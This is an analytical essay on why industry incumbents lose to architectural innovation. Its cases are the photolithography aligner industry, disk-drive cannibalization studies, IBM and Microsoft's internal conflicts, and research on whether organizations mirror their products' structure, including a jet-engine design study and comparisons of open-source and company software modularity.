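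The industry's first change of leader happened within one generation of equipment and didn't require a new architecture. Henderson and Clark's own history therefore doesn't quite support their claim that each of the four waves of architectural innovation brought a new entrant to the top of the industry. The first leader, Kulicke and Soffa, introduced a successful contact aligner in 1965 and had nearly all of what was then a very small market. By 1974 Cobilt and Kasper had replaced it, also with contact aligners. (Henderson and Clark's dates are a little inconsistent. They write that Kulicke and Soffa's near-monopoly lasted nine years, but also that Kasper had about half of the contact market by 1973.) According to SemiWiki, three former Kasper engineers had founded Cobilt, and its parent company contributed a system for aligning the layers automatically.

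Canon's proximity aligners never made it the industry leader. A US International Trade Commission study, *Global Competitiveness of U.S. Advanced-Technology Manufacturing Industries* (Fletcher, Puffert and colleagues, 1991), dates Canon's machine to 1979, when Perkin-Elmer was already well established. In 1982 Perkin-Elmer had 33% of the whole market, Canon 16%, Nikon 14% and GCA 10%. GCA still had 48% of stepper sales in 1984, but Nikon had caught up by 1985, so GCA probably didn't lead the whole market for long, if it ever did.

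On this reading, industry leadership changed four times, passing from Kulicke and Soffa to Cobilt and Kasper, then to Perkin-Elmer, then to GCA, and finally to Nikon. Three of those changes followed a new architecture. That is still striking, because Henderson and Clark found that the established firm had invested heavily in the next generation in nearly every case.

### Kasper, which had the machine first

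Kasper Instruments was founded in 1968 and had several very good designers. In five years they reduced the smallest feature its contact aligners could print from 15 microns to 5. In 1973 Kasper became the first firm to sell a contact aligner that could also work as a proximity aligner. Almost half the machines it sold from 1974 on had this ability, but customers rarely used it.

The trouble was the gap-setting mechanism. In a contact aligner, the mechanism only holds the mask and wafer apart while the operator lines them up. The two press against each other during the exposure, which keeps them parallel, so a slightly inaccurate mechanism does little harm. In a proximity aligner the mask and wafer never touch, so the mechanism has to set the mask at exactly the right height and keep it parallel to the wafer. Kasper thought of its new machine as a modified contact aligner and made only slight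 changes to the mechanism.

Customers complained that the layers didn't line up. The cause could be an inaccurate gap-setting mechanism or wafers distorted during other steps in making the chips. In Kasper's experience with contact aligners, processing was usually to blame, so the company assumed it was again and spent very little time on the mechanism. This is an information filter of the kind Henderson and Clark describe, because Kasper received the complaints but interpreted them through its past experience.

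Then Canon introduced its own proximity aligner, and a team at Kasper evaluated it by the criteria they used for their own machines. Those criteria came from years of work on contact aligners. The team concluded that Canon's machine was "merely a copy," since it had the same components and did the same job. They missed the most important difference, the redesigned gap mechanism, because they didn't consider that part important.

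This is the study's best evidence of a recognition failure. Kasper had skilled engineers, a similar machine of its own, the rival product to examine and a strong reason to get the answer right. Part of what it lacked was ordinary component knowledge of how to build a sufficiently accurate mechanism, but it didn't try very hard to learn this because it thought its existing mechanism was fine.

The case is weaker as an explanation of why Kasper went out of business. Kasper's sales fell steadily until it left the industry in 1981. If Fletcher and colleagues are right that Canon entered in 1979, Canon can account for only the last part of that decline. Perkin-Elmer had been selling projection aligners, which were a much better way of printing wafers, since the mid-1970s. Ed Segal, who sold aligners for Kasper and then for Cobilt, recalled in the interviews on SemiWiki that Perkin-Elmer took over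 the market. Cobilt tried to build a projection aligner and failed badly. Henderson and Clark also mention that Kasper had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and that its top management changed several times in the late 1970s.

Even so, the misunderstanding may have hurt Kasper a lot. Fletcher and colleagues write that Canon's machine was so much better than earlier proximity aligners that many chip makers bought it instead of more expensive projection aligners and steppers. If Kasper had fixed its mechanism in 1974, it might have had a cheap alternative to the Micralign five years before Canon did.

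### Perkin-Elmer and the stepper

When steppers appeared, Perkin-Elmer's engineers compared them with their own scanners. Henderson and Clark report that the engineers correctly forecast how the individual components of both machines would improve, but misjudged how those improvements, including better resists and lenses, would work together. The combination gave the stepper a decisive advantage.

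Henderson and Clark don't explain the interaction in detail, but the two formulas suggest how it could work. A larger lens prints finer features but reduces depth of focus. A better resist lowers k, so the same lens can print finer features without losing depth of focus. A stepper could gain from both, but a scanner would gain mainly from the resist because, according to Henderson, it was very difficult to increase the numerical aperture of its mirrors beyond 0.167. An engineer could therefore forecast resists and lenses accurately and still underestimate how much a stepper would improve by using them together.

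Perkin-Elmer did try a new architecture in the mid-1980s, a "step-and-scan" machine that scanned each small area of the wafer before stepping to the next. According to Fletcher and colleagues, it spent well over $100 million on the machine by most estimates. The project failed and ended Perkin-Elmer's role as a major supplier of optical aligners. It sold the business to Silicon Valley Group, whose chief executive recalled in the SemiWiki interviews that the machine broke down more than once an hour on average. He also thought its basic technology was very good, and his company got it working after two and a half years and tens of millions of dollars. Chip History describes the modern scanning stepper as a merger of the same two approaches, scanning and stepping.

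Perkin-Elmer misjudged one new architecture, then picked a promising one early but couldn't build it reliably. The second episode looks like an implementation failure, although the machine may just have been very hard to build.

### GCA and Nikon

GCA's engineers, like Kasper's, at first called their rival's machine a copy of their own. They later recognized that Nikon's stepper was a threat but still couldn't match it. GCA organized its engineers by component, and its departments communicated along lines set by the architecture of its first stepper. Henderson and Clark write that these engineers could push each component to its limits but had great difficulty understanding why Nikon's machine was better. Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted with the rest of the stepper. Because these changes were to the connections between components, few people at GCA were responsible for understanding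 them.

GCA's first reaction, that Nikon had copied its stepper, may have been partly right. Fletcher and colleagues quote consultants who wrote in a memorandum that Nikon had access to a GCA stepper and imitated it "with considerable improvements." One early user reportedly called Nikon's machine the best built and best adjusted GCA stepper. An executive at Nikon's American subsidiary insisted that Nikon had developed it independently. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Nikon had made lenses for photo-repeaters, the mask-making machines from which GCA developed its stepper, and had even suggested that GCA adapt one to expose wafers. These accounts mostly concern Nikon's early machines, and even if those were copies, the second generation could still have had a different set of critical relationships.

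Customers also had simpler reasons to leave GCA. In the same memorandum, the consultants described its stepper as unreliable, slow and difficult to operate by 1980. Japanese chip makers had begun to set their own performance standards, but GCA believed that machines good enough for American customers should be good enough for them. European officials in the semiconductor industry told the Commission's staff that the ultraviolet light in GCA's machines tended to damage the lenses. This evidence could reflect either another case of an old filter keeping out new information or just poor service.

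Nikon got a lot of help from its customers. The head of Silicon Valley Group's lithography business testified that Nikon's first prototype was "a very lousy machine," but that Japanese chip makers put it in a factory next to a GCA stepper and spent three to four years comparing their strengths and weaknesses. Whoever was right about the Nikon machine's origins, Nikon's engineers would have learned from this comparison how the whole machine behaved in production.

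Public money also helped. In 1976 the Japanese government and five large electronics companies began a joint research programme, the VLSI Project, to catch up with IBM in chip manufacturing. According to Pieczulewski (1995), *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers*, Nikon and Canon weren't members but received contracts for prototypes. Canon's contract covered only a fifth to a quarter of its development costs. The specifications were more valuable than the money, because both companies learned from them what five large customers would want. By 1984 Nikon had 60% of the Japanese stepper market and GCA had 30%.

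GCA was also caught in a wider decline. American companies' share of world sales of wafer-exposure equipment fell from 58% in 1982 to 18% in 1989. Fletcher and colleagues found that American suppliers lost share in every major category of chip-making equipment during the 1980s, including furnaces and assembly machines. Unless new architectures arrived in all of these categories at once, the decline must have had a broader cause. One cause was that Japanese chip makers were growing fast and bought most of their equipment from Japanese suppliers.

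### Optics, suppliers and the boundaries of the firm

The newcomers were experienced firms that did not come to the problem fresh. Perkin-Elmer was a leading US optical company and began working on projection machines under an Air Force contract in 1967. GCA already made photo-repeaters. Canon began an internal project to develop aligners in 1970, and Nikon had been grinding high-resolution microscope lenses since 1925. Good optics became more valuable as circuits became smaller, so some firms may have taken the lead simply because they were better at making that one component.

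Henderson's later account partly supports this. She writes that Nikon and Canon made a series of breakthroughs in lens design in the early 1980s that took years to reach their Western rivals. These were advances in component knowledge, and they would have given Nikon an advantage over GCA even if GCA had understood the new architecture perfectly. But better lenses can't explain the Kasper case, where the important difference was in the mechanism that held the mask.

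An aligner maker's success also depended on other firms' products, because an aligner is of little use without good masks and resist. When Perkin-Elmer took sample wafers to chip makers in 1973, several were unimpressed because Perkin-Elmer had little experience processing resist and had spoiled the patterns its machine had printed. Raytheon, one of the chip makers, sent someone to teach Perkin-Elmer's staff how to process resist.

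Adner and Kapoor later studied this dependence in the same industry, across nine generations from 1962 to 2005. The Tuck School of Business's *Upstream, Downstream in an Innovation Ecosystem* reports that being early with a new machine brought no advantage when the products customers needed alongside it weren't ready. Adner and Kapoor's explanation is compatible with Henderson and Clark's, but it doesn't require anyone to misunderstand a rival's design.

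Henderson and Clark give less evidence about organizational structure than about misjudgment. They describe a division into component groups at only one of the three incumbents, GCA, and don't say how Canon or Nikon organized their engineers. Readers therefore can't check whether the winners were organized differently.

Henderson and Clark also studied communication within single firms, but one of the most important relationships at GCA, between the lens and the mechanical system, involved two firms. GCA bought its lenses from outside, and the one in its first stepper came from the German company Zeiss. Nikon made both its lenses and its focusing controls. When controlling distortion came to depend mainly on how the lens and the mechanical system worked together, Nikon could work on both in-house, whereas GCA needed a supplier's cooperation. Adner and Kapoor found that making parts in-house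 became more effective as a generation of the technology matured. GCA still designed the whole stepper, so it had strong reason to find out why Nikon's was better. If separate firms had sold only lenses, stages and light sources, there might have been no firm with that reason, and Henderson and Clark's study contains no example of such a market.

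## Blindness or weak incentive: the statistical evidence

An incumbent can lose its market without misunderstanding anything, because a product that replaces its own is worth less to it than to a newcomer. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year from its current machine, and a new machine would earn its seller $15 million a year but make the old one worthless. A newcomer that develops the new machine gains $15 million a year, while the incumbent gains $5 million because it gives up the $10 million it already earns. Economists call this cannibalization, or the replacement effect, and trace it to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow. An incumbent may therefore spend little on the new machine because it has calculated that it would gain less than a newcomer.

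But the sum leaves out the rival. If the newcomer will certainly launch the machine unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent will earn either $15 million or nothing, so both firms have the same amount at stake. The newcomer still has more reason to hurry, because nobody knows when a research project will succeed, and each year of delay earns the incumbent another $10 million and the newcomer nothing.

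With a smaller improvement, the incumbent has more reason to invest than the newcomer. Suppose a slightly better machine would earn the incumbent 12 if it kept the market to itself. If the newcomer launched the machine instead, competition would push prices down, leaving the incumbent with 5 and the newcomer with 4. The incumbent therefore has 7 at stake and the newcomer only 4. Economists call innovating to keep a rival out "preemption". On this theory, incumbents should lead in small improvements, and newcomers should lead when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

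Henderson and Clark's theory often predicts the same winners as the weak-incentive explanation, because small improvements tend to suit a firm's habits and large changes tend not to. A list of winners therefore can't show whether the losers spent too little or spent plenty and got little for it.

### What the incumbents' research money bought

In *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, Henderson (1993) tried to separate blindness from weak incentive using data from the photolithography field study. She found that established firms invested more than entrants in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when established firms tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than that of entrants.

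It matters that Henderson looked at both spending and productivity. If an incumbent spends twice as much as an entrant but each dollar achieves a third as much, the incumbent gets two-thirds of the entrant's result. Anyone who saw only the results might conclude that it hadn't tried hard enough. Conversely, a firm that knows its research on a new product is unproductive may sensibly spend less on it, and someone looking only at its budget might blame cannibalization. Henderson argues that if organizational problems are significant, testing the economic theory by itself will give misleading or noisy results.

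The word "radical" has two meanings here, and neither is quite the one in the two-by-two table of innovations. An innovation is radical in the economic sense if the old product can no longer compete with the new one. It is radical in the organizational sense if it makes much of what a firm knows, or how it works, obsolete. The theories disagree only when an innovation is radical in one sense and incremental in the other:

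| | Organizationally incremental | Organizationally radical |
|---|---|---|
| **Economically incremental** | Both theories favor incumbents | Economic theory favors incumbents, organizational theory favors entrants |
| **Economically radical** | Economic theory favors entrants, organizational theory favors incumbents | Both theories favor entrants |

According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, all the aligner innovations in the data were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organizational sense. The economic classification is plausible because firms kept selling older kinds of aligner after new ones appeared. It puts the industry in the top row of the table, where a weak incentive shouldn't have held incumbents back. Incumbents did invest heavily, but their research was less productive when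 the innovation was organizationally radical.

This is good evidence against weak incentives as the main explanation in this industry, but weaker evidence for blindness, because a firm's research can be unproductive for other reasons. The data covered each project's costs and sales, so anything that raised a newcomer's sales, including Nikon's better lenses and the help it got from customers, would tend to make its research look more productive. "Significantly" means only that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the difference, not that the difference was large. The test also can't independently confirm the industry's history, because it uses the same small group of firms.

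### Disk-drive makers that waited

The best evidence for weak incentives comes from another industry, hard disk drives. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2017) studied drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and found that cannibalization could explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants.

Disk drives shrank from 14-inch to 2.5-inch disks over five generations. In an earlier draft, Igami (2013) writes that a firm moving to a smaller disk had to find a workable configuration of components by trial and error before it could build assembly lines, so these changes had much in common with architectural innovation. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

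The draft concentrates on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch between them, and from this worked out how much firms would earn with any given number of competitors. He then estimated the costs of innovation that best accounted for what the firms did, assuming that they looked ahead and understood how the market would develop.

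Igami then ran simulations that removed one motive at a time. To remove cannibalization, he split each incumbent into two independent firms, one selling old drives and the other free to launch new ones. Averaged over the early years, the gap between the shares of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drive fell from 10.3 percentage points to 5.3. Without preemption, the gap grew to 16.5 points, so fear of rivals had been making incumbents adopt sooner.

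Igami estimates that innovating cost an incumbent 1.99 and an entrant 4.60, in the model's units. The entrant's figure includes the cost of becoming a disk-drive maker, so the gap doesn't by itself show that incumbents were at least as good at innovating. A firm could recover 4.00 by selling up and leaving. If entry also cost 4.00, the innovation itself cost an entrant only 0.60, less than a third of what it cost an incumbent. Igami leans towards this reading but notes that the model can't separate the two costs exactly. Even the study that best supports the weak-incentive explanation therefore leaves open the possibility that incumbents were less capable.

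The method also can't detect blindness, because it assumes that firms understand their market. A firm that overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and a firm that deliberately waited would look the same in the data. The method measures only whether and when a firm shipped a new drive, not how good the drive was. Kasper would count as a success by that measure, since it was the first to sell a proximity aligner.

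Blindness was probably less of a danger in disk drives. Igami notes that the industry widely shared its technological roadmap and its expectations about future product standards, so firms knew roughly what the next drive would be and had to decide whether and when to make it. Cannibalization could easily have mattered more there than it did among aligner makers.

### A limit that the whole industry believed in

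A shared forecast can still be wrong. In her history of optical lithography, Henderson found that since 1977 industry experts had been confidently predicting the end of aligners that used light. They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams to take over, because the much shorter wavelengths of these beams should allow them to print finer features.

The experts started from the formula for the smallest feature, k × wavelength ÷ NA, where NA measures the size of the lens. For the scanners of the late 1970s, this gave 2.6 microns. The experts thought light with a wavelength below about 0.24 microns would be difficult to use, so they put the ultimate limit at 1.44 microns.

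They had a reason for not expecting larger lenses to help. Chip makers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus about three times the size of the smallest feature, as a margin for error. With k at 1, the formulas for depth of focus and smallest feature turn this requirement into:

0.5 × wavelength ÷ NA² = 3 × wavelength ÷ NA

The wavelength cancels out, leaving an NA of 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.167. By this reasoning, a larger lens would be useless at any wavelength, because chip makers couldn't keep the wafer in focus.

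The formulas were right, but the numbers that the experts put into them didn't stay fixed:

| | k | Wavelength (microns) | NA | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines of the late 1970s** | 1 | 0.436 | 0.167 | 2.6 |
| **Predicted limit** | 1 | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| **Larger lenses, smaller focus margin** | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| **Better resists and process control as well** | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

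Henderson traces the figure of 0.167 to three assumptions. The experts assumed that aligners would keep using the scanner's mirrors, which were very hard to enlarge, but steppers used glass lenses instead. They thought lens-making was a mature technology, shortly before Nikon and Canon made a series of advances in it. They also treated the chip makers' margin for error as fixed, but by 1994 leading chip makers had learned to manage with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest feature, and the same calculation then allows an NA of 0.5. Better resists and tighter production control meanwhile lowered k to about 0.8 in factories and to 0.5 or less in research settings.

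By 1994 experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected leading chip makers to replace optical machines within three or four years, but that forecast also failed.

The belief affected investment. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print features of 1 to 1.5 microns, which would have been enough if optical machines had stopped where the experts expected. By 1994 an X-ray machine had to print features of about 0.1 microns to be worth buying, and sufficiently accurate masks were proving hard to make. IBM alone had invested over a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. Some of that was probably insurance, since a large chip maker might reasonably back more than one technology.

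This matters for the theory because firms with no old product to protect made the same mistake. Backers of X-ray and electron-beam machines underestimated their competition even though they were new and gained nothing by it. Henderson's explanation resembles the one for incumbents. After years of improving one design, people took the state of lenses, resists and customers' skills for granted, and mistook current performance for a physical limit. However, only one of these three assumptions was about the aligner's architecture, and Nikon and Canon made better lenses despite the belief in a limit.

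### Two businesses inside one firm

Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, offer a third explanation, for firms that understand a new market and want to be in it. An incumbent usually has a brand, a sales force and factories that should be useful in the new business. If its habits are the problem, it could set up a separate unit organized like an entrant. They ask why that doesn't work.

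They answer that a firm can't divide everything it owns. A reputation for reliability belongs to the whole company, however independent its units are, and customers will judge each unit by what the others do. If the old market rewards one kind of reputation and the new market another, sharing it hurts at least one of the businesses. Economists call this a diseconomy of scope, meaning that two businesses do worse together than apart. The managers of the two units will also fight over the shared asset, and only selling one of the businesses fully solves the problem.

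IBM is one of their two cases. In the early 1980s it entered the personal computer market with an entirely new division, which grew into a $4 billion business and would have been the world's third-largest computer maker on its own. But the PC division shared IBM's reputation and corporate customer relationships with the division that sold mainframes, the large computers on which IBM had built its success. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that conflict with the mainframe division forced the PC division into strategic errors, and that IBM lost control of PC standards as a result.

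Microsoft had a similar experience in the late 1990s. It was slow to see the internet's importance, but then it created a separate engineering group that grew to more than 4,000 people, and it won the largest share of the browser market. In both companies, the conflict ended when senior management gave the old business control over the new one, which Bresnahan and colleagues say "effectively crippled the new business."

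This problem differs from cannibalization, although the two often occur together. At IBM, sharing assets was already costly before PCs and mainframes began to affect each other's sales. It also differs from blindness, since both firms had the technical skills and recognized the opportunity soon enough to invest heavily. The evidence shows that the problem can occur but gives little idea of how often, since it comes from two very large firms that the researchers chose partly because their histories were well documented.

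Internal conflict does not always work against a new technology either. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* models a firm in which managers who would lose from a technology do damage if the firm adopts it, and managers who would gain do damage if the firm rejects it. Suppose one division would gain 6 from adoption and another would lose 4, and the disappointed managers do damage equal to half of what they lose or forgo. Adopting leaves the firm with 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, and rejecting leaves it with −3. The firm should still adopt, although the dispute wipes out the net gain of 2. When both sides can do damage in the same proportion to their losses, conflict never changes the decision.

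The result changes if the old division is more powerful, as it may well be when it brings in most of the money. If its managers can do damage worth their full loss of 4, and the new division's managers only a tenth of their 6, adopting leaves the firm with −2 and rejecting with −0.6. The firm then rejects a technology that would have made it better off without the conflict.

Some incumbents move too early. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* says that Blockbuster, the video rental chain, was the first firm to offer video on demand over the internet, in the early 2000s, when too few homes had broadband. Encyclopaedia Britannica was the first encyclopedia on the web, in 1995, but ran into conflict with its own sales force. These examples don't show how often incumbents lead, but they caution against the "incumbent's curse", the belief that established firms almost never pioneer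 the next product. Firms that missed a change are easy to remember, but a fair count would also have to include those that didn't.

### Separating the explanations

Neither blindness nor weak incentives easily explains what happened at General Motors. In her 2020 article on innovation, Henderson writes that GM took nearly twenty years to respond effectively to Toyota's arrival in the American market, even though a joint venture gave it deep insight into how Toyota worked. Toyota relied on teams of factory workers who looked for problems and suggested solutions. No formal contract could specify this behavior in advance, so workers had to trust that the company would treat them fairly in return, and GM couldn't create that trust by announcing it.

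Henderson has come to believe that a shared purpose beyond profit is the most important factor in whether a firm masters architectural innovation, partly because it helps to build trust. She presents this link as a hypothesis, and her evidence is mostly qualitative. The GM example also concerns ways of working more than product design. But it shows that a firm can know what its rival does, have every reason to copy it and still take decades to do so, so a slow response doesn't prove blindness.

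Blindness and weak incentives may also reinforce each other. Kaplan and Henderson argue that a firm's incentives and its ways of seeing the world are intertwined. For example, a fan company that pays its engineers for better blades will probably end up with engineers who focus mainly on blades.

Researchers could still learn a lot by comparing innovations that threaten an incumbent's existing sales equally but differ in whether they change the architecture. Incumbents should do equally badly against both kinds if weak incentives are the whole explanation, but worse against architectural changes if outdated architectural knowledge is to blame. Henderson's 1993 study comes closest to this comparison, and its result favors the organizational explanation, but it covers only one industry.

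Spin-offs would help show whether an incumbent struggles because of outdated knowledge or because of assets its new business shares with the old one. Suppose the incumbent sells the new business, along with its engineers, to an owner with no stake in the old product. The business no longer has old sales to protect or a reputation to share, but its engineers still know the same things. If it starts to do well, the parent company was probably the obstacle. If the engineers keep making the same mistakes, the problem is more likely to be what they know.

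The most direct evidence would be what engineers wrote about a rival's product before anyone knew whether it would succeed. Even then, people whose department would lose from a new design have a motive to belittle it. Kasper had less of that motive when it dismissed Canon's aligner, because it already sold a similar machine, so its dismissal is a more convincing case of blindness. But a memo written by its evaluation team at the time would be stronger evidence than interviews conducted years later.

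## Do organizations copy the structure of their products?

Henderson and Clark's theory holds only if a firm's communication follows the structure of its product, but they clearly described this pattern at only one firm, GCA. Other researchers have since directly measured how closely who works with whom in an organization matches which parts of the product depend on each other. They usually call this match "mirroring".

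### Conway's law

The idea is older than Henderson and Clark's paper. In 1968 the computer scientist Melvin Conway wrote that organizations can only produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". Programmers call this Conway's law.

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) sets out his reasoning. Before anyone can design a large system, somebody has to divide it up provisionally and give each piece to a group. People then talk a lot within their group and little outside it. Parts rarely fit together by luck, so if two parts of a finished system work together, their designers must have communicated to agree on an interface. If the designers never communicated, the parts may still affect each other in ways nobody planned, and the system may break down.

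Conway argued that an organization's structure shapes the design of its products. At about the same time, the organization theorist James Thompson argued that the work should shape the organization, with managers grouping people whose tasks depend on each other. The mirroring hypothesis predicts only that the structures of the organization and the product will match, whichever came first.

Colfer and Baldwin explain how to check for a match with an example of three tasks. Alice does the first, Bob the second and Carol the third. Bob's task depends on Alice's, so if she changes something he may have to change something too. Nothing else depends on anything:

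| | Alice's task | Bob's task | Carol's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's task** | – | | |
| **Bob's task** | depends | – | |
| **Carol's task** | | | – |

A researcher then makes a second table with the same rows and columns, and marks who has a working tie with whom. A tie can mean that two people communicate, work in the same place or share an employer. If the organization mirrors the work, Bob and Alice have a tie and Carol has none, so the marks fall in the same cell of both tables.

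Comparing the tables also reveals two kinds of mismatch, since people whose tasks depend on each other may have no contact, and others may have contact for no known technical reason. If a new design makes Carol's task depend on Alice's, the first table gains a mark at once, but the second gains one only when they start talking.

### A jet engine with 54 components

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) is the most detailed study of this kind inside one company. It examines how Pratt & Whitney designed the PW4098, a large commercial aircraft engine. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the combustion chamber. Of the 60 design teams, 54 were each responsible for one component, and the other six were responsible for making the engine work as a whole.

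Experienced engineers told the researchers which components depended on which, for example because one transferred heat or vibration to another or limited the space it could occupy. This gave 569 design interfaces. The researchers then asked the teams whom they had gone to for technical information during detailed design, and found 423 interactions between component teams. Both counts are directional, since one component can depend on another without the reverse being true. With 54 components there are 54 × 53 = 2,862 possible cases:

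| | Design interface | No known design interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Team interaction** | 349 | 74 |
| **No team interaction** | 220 | 2,219 |

The two tables agree in 90% of cases, but most of that agreement comes from pairs of unconnected components whose teams didn't talk. The tables would have agreed in 80% of cases even if no team had talked to any other. A more informative figure is the 39% of interfaces (220 of 569) that had no matching interaction.

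The match was still much better than chance. In an earlier thesis on the same engine, *Analyzing the Effects of Product Architecture on Technical Communication*, Sosa (2000) calculated that 423 interactions scattered at random would have matched about 84 interfaces. The actual number was 349.

Of the 220 interfaces without an interaction, 176 were between components in different systems. Pratt & Whitney had grouped its component teams by system, so these were also gaps between groups of teams. The type of system mattered too. Six systems had interfaces mainly with a few neighbours, and Sosa and colleagues call these modular. The other two, which included the engine's external parts and controls, ran through the whole engine, and they call these integrative. An online supplement by Sosa and colleagues gives the figures:

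| Interfaces | Number | Share with a matching interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one system** | 231 | 81% |
| **Between systems, at least one of them integrative** | 228 | 54% |
| **Between two modular systems** | 110 | 36% |

The engineers chose their contacts in other groups well, but had too few to cover every interface. Within groups, teams used 208 of the 328 possible links, or 63%, so even random conversation would have covered most of the interfaces there. Between groups, they used 215 of 2,534, or about 8%, yet those links covered 48% of the interfaces. When Sosa and colleagues allowed for this clustering in their statistical models, the tendency for interactions to match interfaces was stronger between groups than within them.

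The engineers also didn't reliably cover the most important interfaces first. Sosa and colleagues classed an interface as strong if it involved several kinds of dependency and had a large effect on how a component worked. Within groups, 87% of strong interfaces had a matching interaction, compared with 72% of weak ones. Between groups, the figures were 54% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces with other groups for weak ones. This closely resembles one of Henderson and Clark's information filters.

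Some of the missing interactions probably did no harm. Within a group, a team could often learn what it needed through a third team. The PW4098 was also a derivative of an earlier engine, so teams may have seen no need to discuss interfaces that hadn't changed. If that were the main reason for the missing interactions, teams should have discussed redesigned interfaces more than unchanged ones. Sosa found no significant difference, although the test was limited.

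Two of the misses, both between modular systems, were expensive. In one case, excessive loads badly damaged parts in early tests, and Pratt & Whitney had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, and the problem was much more costly to fix because nobody discovered it until the first engines were in service.

The company had tried to prevent such problems with a requirements document that teams had to update regularly. But in two cases, teams followed the document, saw no need to meet, and overlooked loads between their components that it didn't mention. The six integration teams were in contact with almost everyone, but Sosa and colleagues found no significant evidence that component teams used them to pass information to each other.

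The 74 interactions without a known interface were often useful. Of these, 53 were between groups, and many concerned real interfaces that the experts had not listed. Some teams had used their experience with earlier engines to look for loads or pressure problems before testing began. After the study, managers made particular teams responsible for several of these interfaces on the next engine, including the loads that would spread through the engine if a fan blade broke off.

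These discoveries also expose a weakness in the method. An interface appears in the data only if an expert lists it or two teams talk about it. Otherwise, the researchers count the two components as unrelated and the teams' silence as a correct match. The method therefore misses interfaces that nobody has noticed, which are the ones Henderson and Clark's theory is about.

*Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) summarizes two other studies of single projects, which suggest that mismatches often do harm. Gokpinar and colleagues studied the development of a vehicle and found that subsystems were of higher quality when their teams' communication matched the technical interfaces with other subsystems. Cataldo and colleagues found that software developers finished tasks faster when their communication matched the dependencies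 in the code. Neither study proves that mismatches caused the worse results, since a good team may both communicate well and build well.

### A review of 142 studies

Pratt & Whitney is one company, so it matters whether the pattern appears elsewhere. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, most of them published between 2000 and 2015. In 68 of these, researchers had mainly asked whether the organization matched the technical structure:

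| Subject | Studies | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole industries** | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Work inside a firm** | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| **Buyers and suppliers** | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| **What firms know** | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Alliances between firms** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Open collaborative projects** | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Excluding those on open projects, 70% of the studies support mirroring, 22% support it partly and 8% don't. This is good evidence that mirroring is common, though not that 70% of organizations do it. Colfer and Baldwin counted each study once, whatever its size, and admit their classification was subjective. The sample is also far from random. More than a quarter of the 142 studies concern software, and few concern services or industries such as mining.

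The smaller groups depart from the pattern. Only two of the six studies of what firms know found a full match. Firms often understood technologies beyond the parts they made, so a list of a firm's tasks can be a poor guide to what its engineers can notice.

Mirroring may also depend on the design staying the same. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* examined 100 components and supply relationships at three firms in the air-conditioning industry. Where the architecture of the components was stable, the firms and their suppliers shared less information about components only loosely connected to the rest of the product, which is sensible as long as those connections stay loose.

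### Open projects and company software

Open collaborative projects are the big exception. Of the studies of these projects, 56% found no match between the structure of the organization and that of the product. Most of these studies concern open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. In one such project, the operating system FreeBSD, developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. In some programming contests, competitors could copy and change each other's code, and the winning entry combined the work of dozens of people who had no reason to cooperate.

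Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to the nature of the product. A programmer can read the current version of the whole program, change something, run it to see what happens, and restore the earlier version if the change does damage. Contributors can therefore get from the program much of the information they would otherwise need from each other. Researchers call this kind of coordination "stigmergy", a term they also use for how social insects coordinate. It works best for small changes that don't depend on what someone else is about to do. A small core group whose members talk often usually handles the more interdependent parts of a program.

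MacCormack and colleagues tested Conway's law differently, by comparing programs from open-source communities with programs that did the same job but came mostly from small teams working in one place. The open-source contributors were scattered across many countries and employers. If a program's design copies how its developers communicate, these communities should write more modular programs, because their members can't easily coordinate changes that affect many files at once.

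To measure modularity, the researchers recorded which files in a program used functions in other files, and then followed these links through any number of steps. Suppose a program has three files, where A uses B and B uses C. A change to C could affect all three files, a change to B could affect two (B and A), and a change to A could affect only itself. That makes 6 of 9 possible effects, or 67%. If a programmer removes the link between B and C, the figure falls to 4 of 9, or 44%. MacCormack and colleagues call this percentage the propagation cost. It is the share of files that a change to an average file could affect:

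| Type of program | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Small or company team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal finance** | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| **Word processor** | Abiword | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| **Spreadsheet** | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| **Operating system** | Linux | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| **Operating system** | Linux | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
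| **Database** | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source program was more modular in every pair, by a factor of about two to six. The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. In the spreadsheet pair, Gnumeric had slightly more direct links for its size than StarCalc, but a change could spread through less than half as much of the program.

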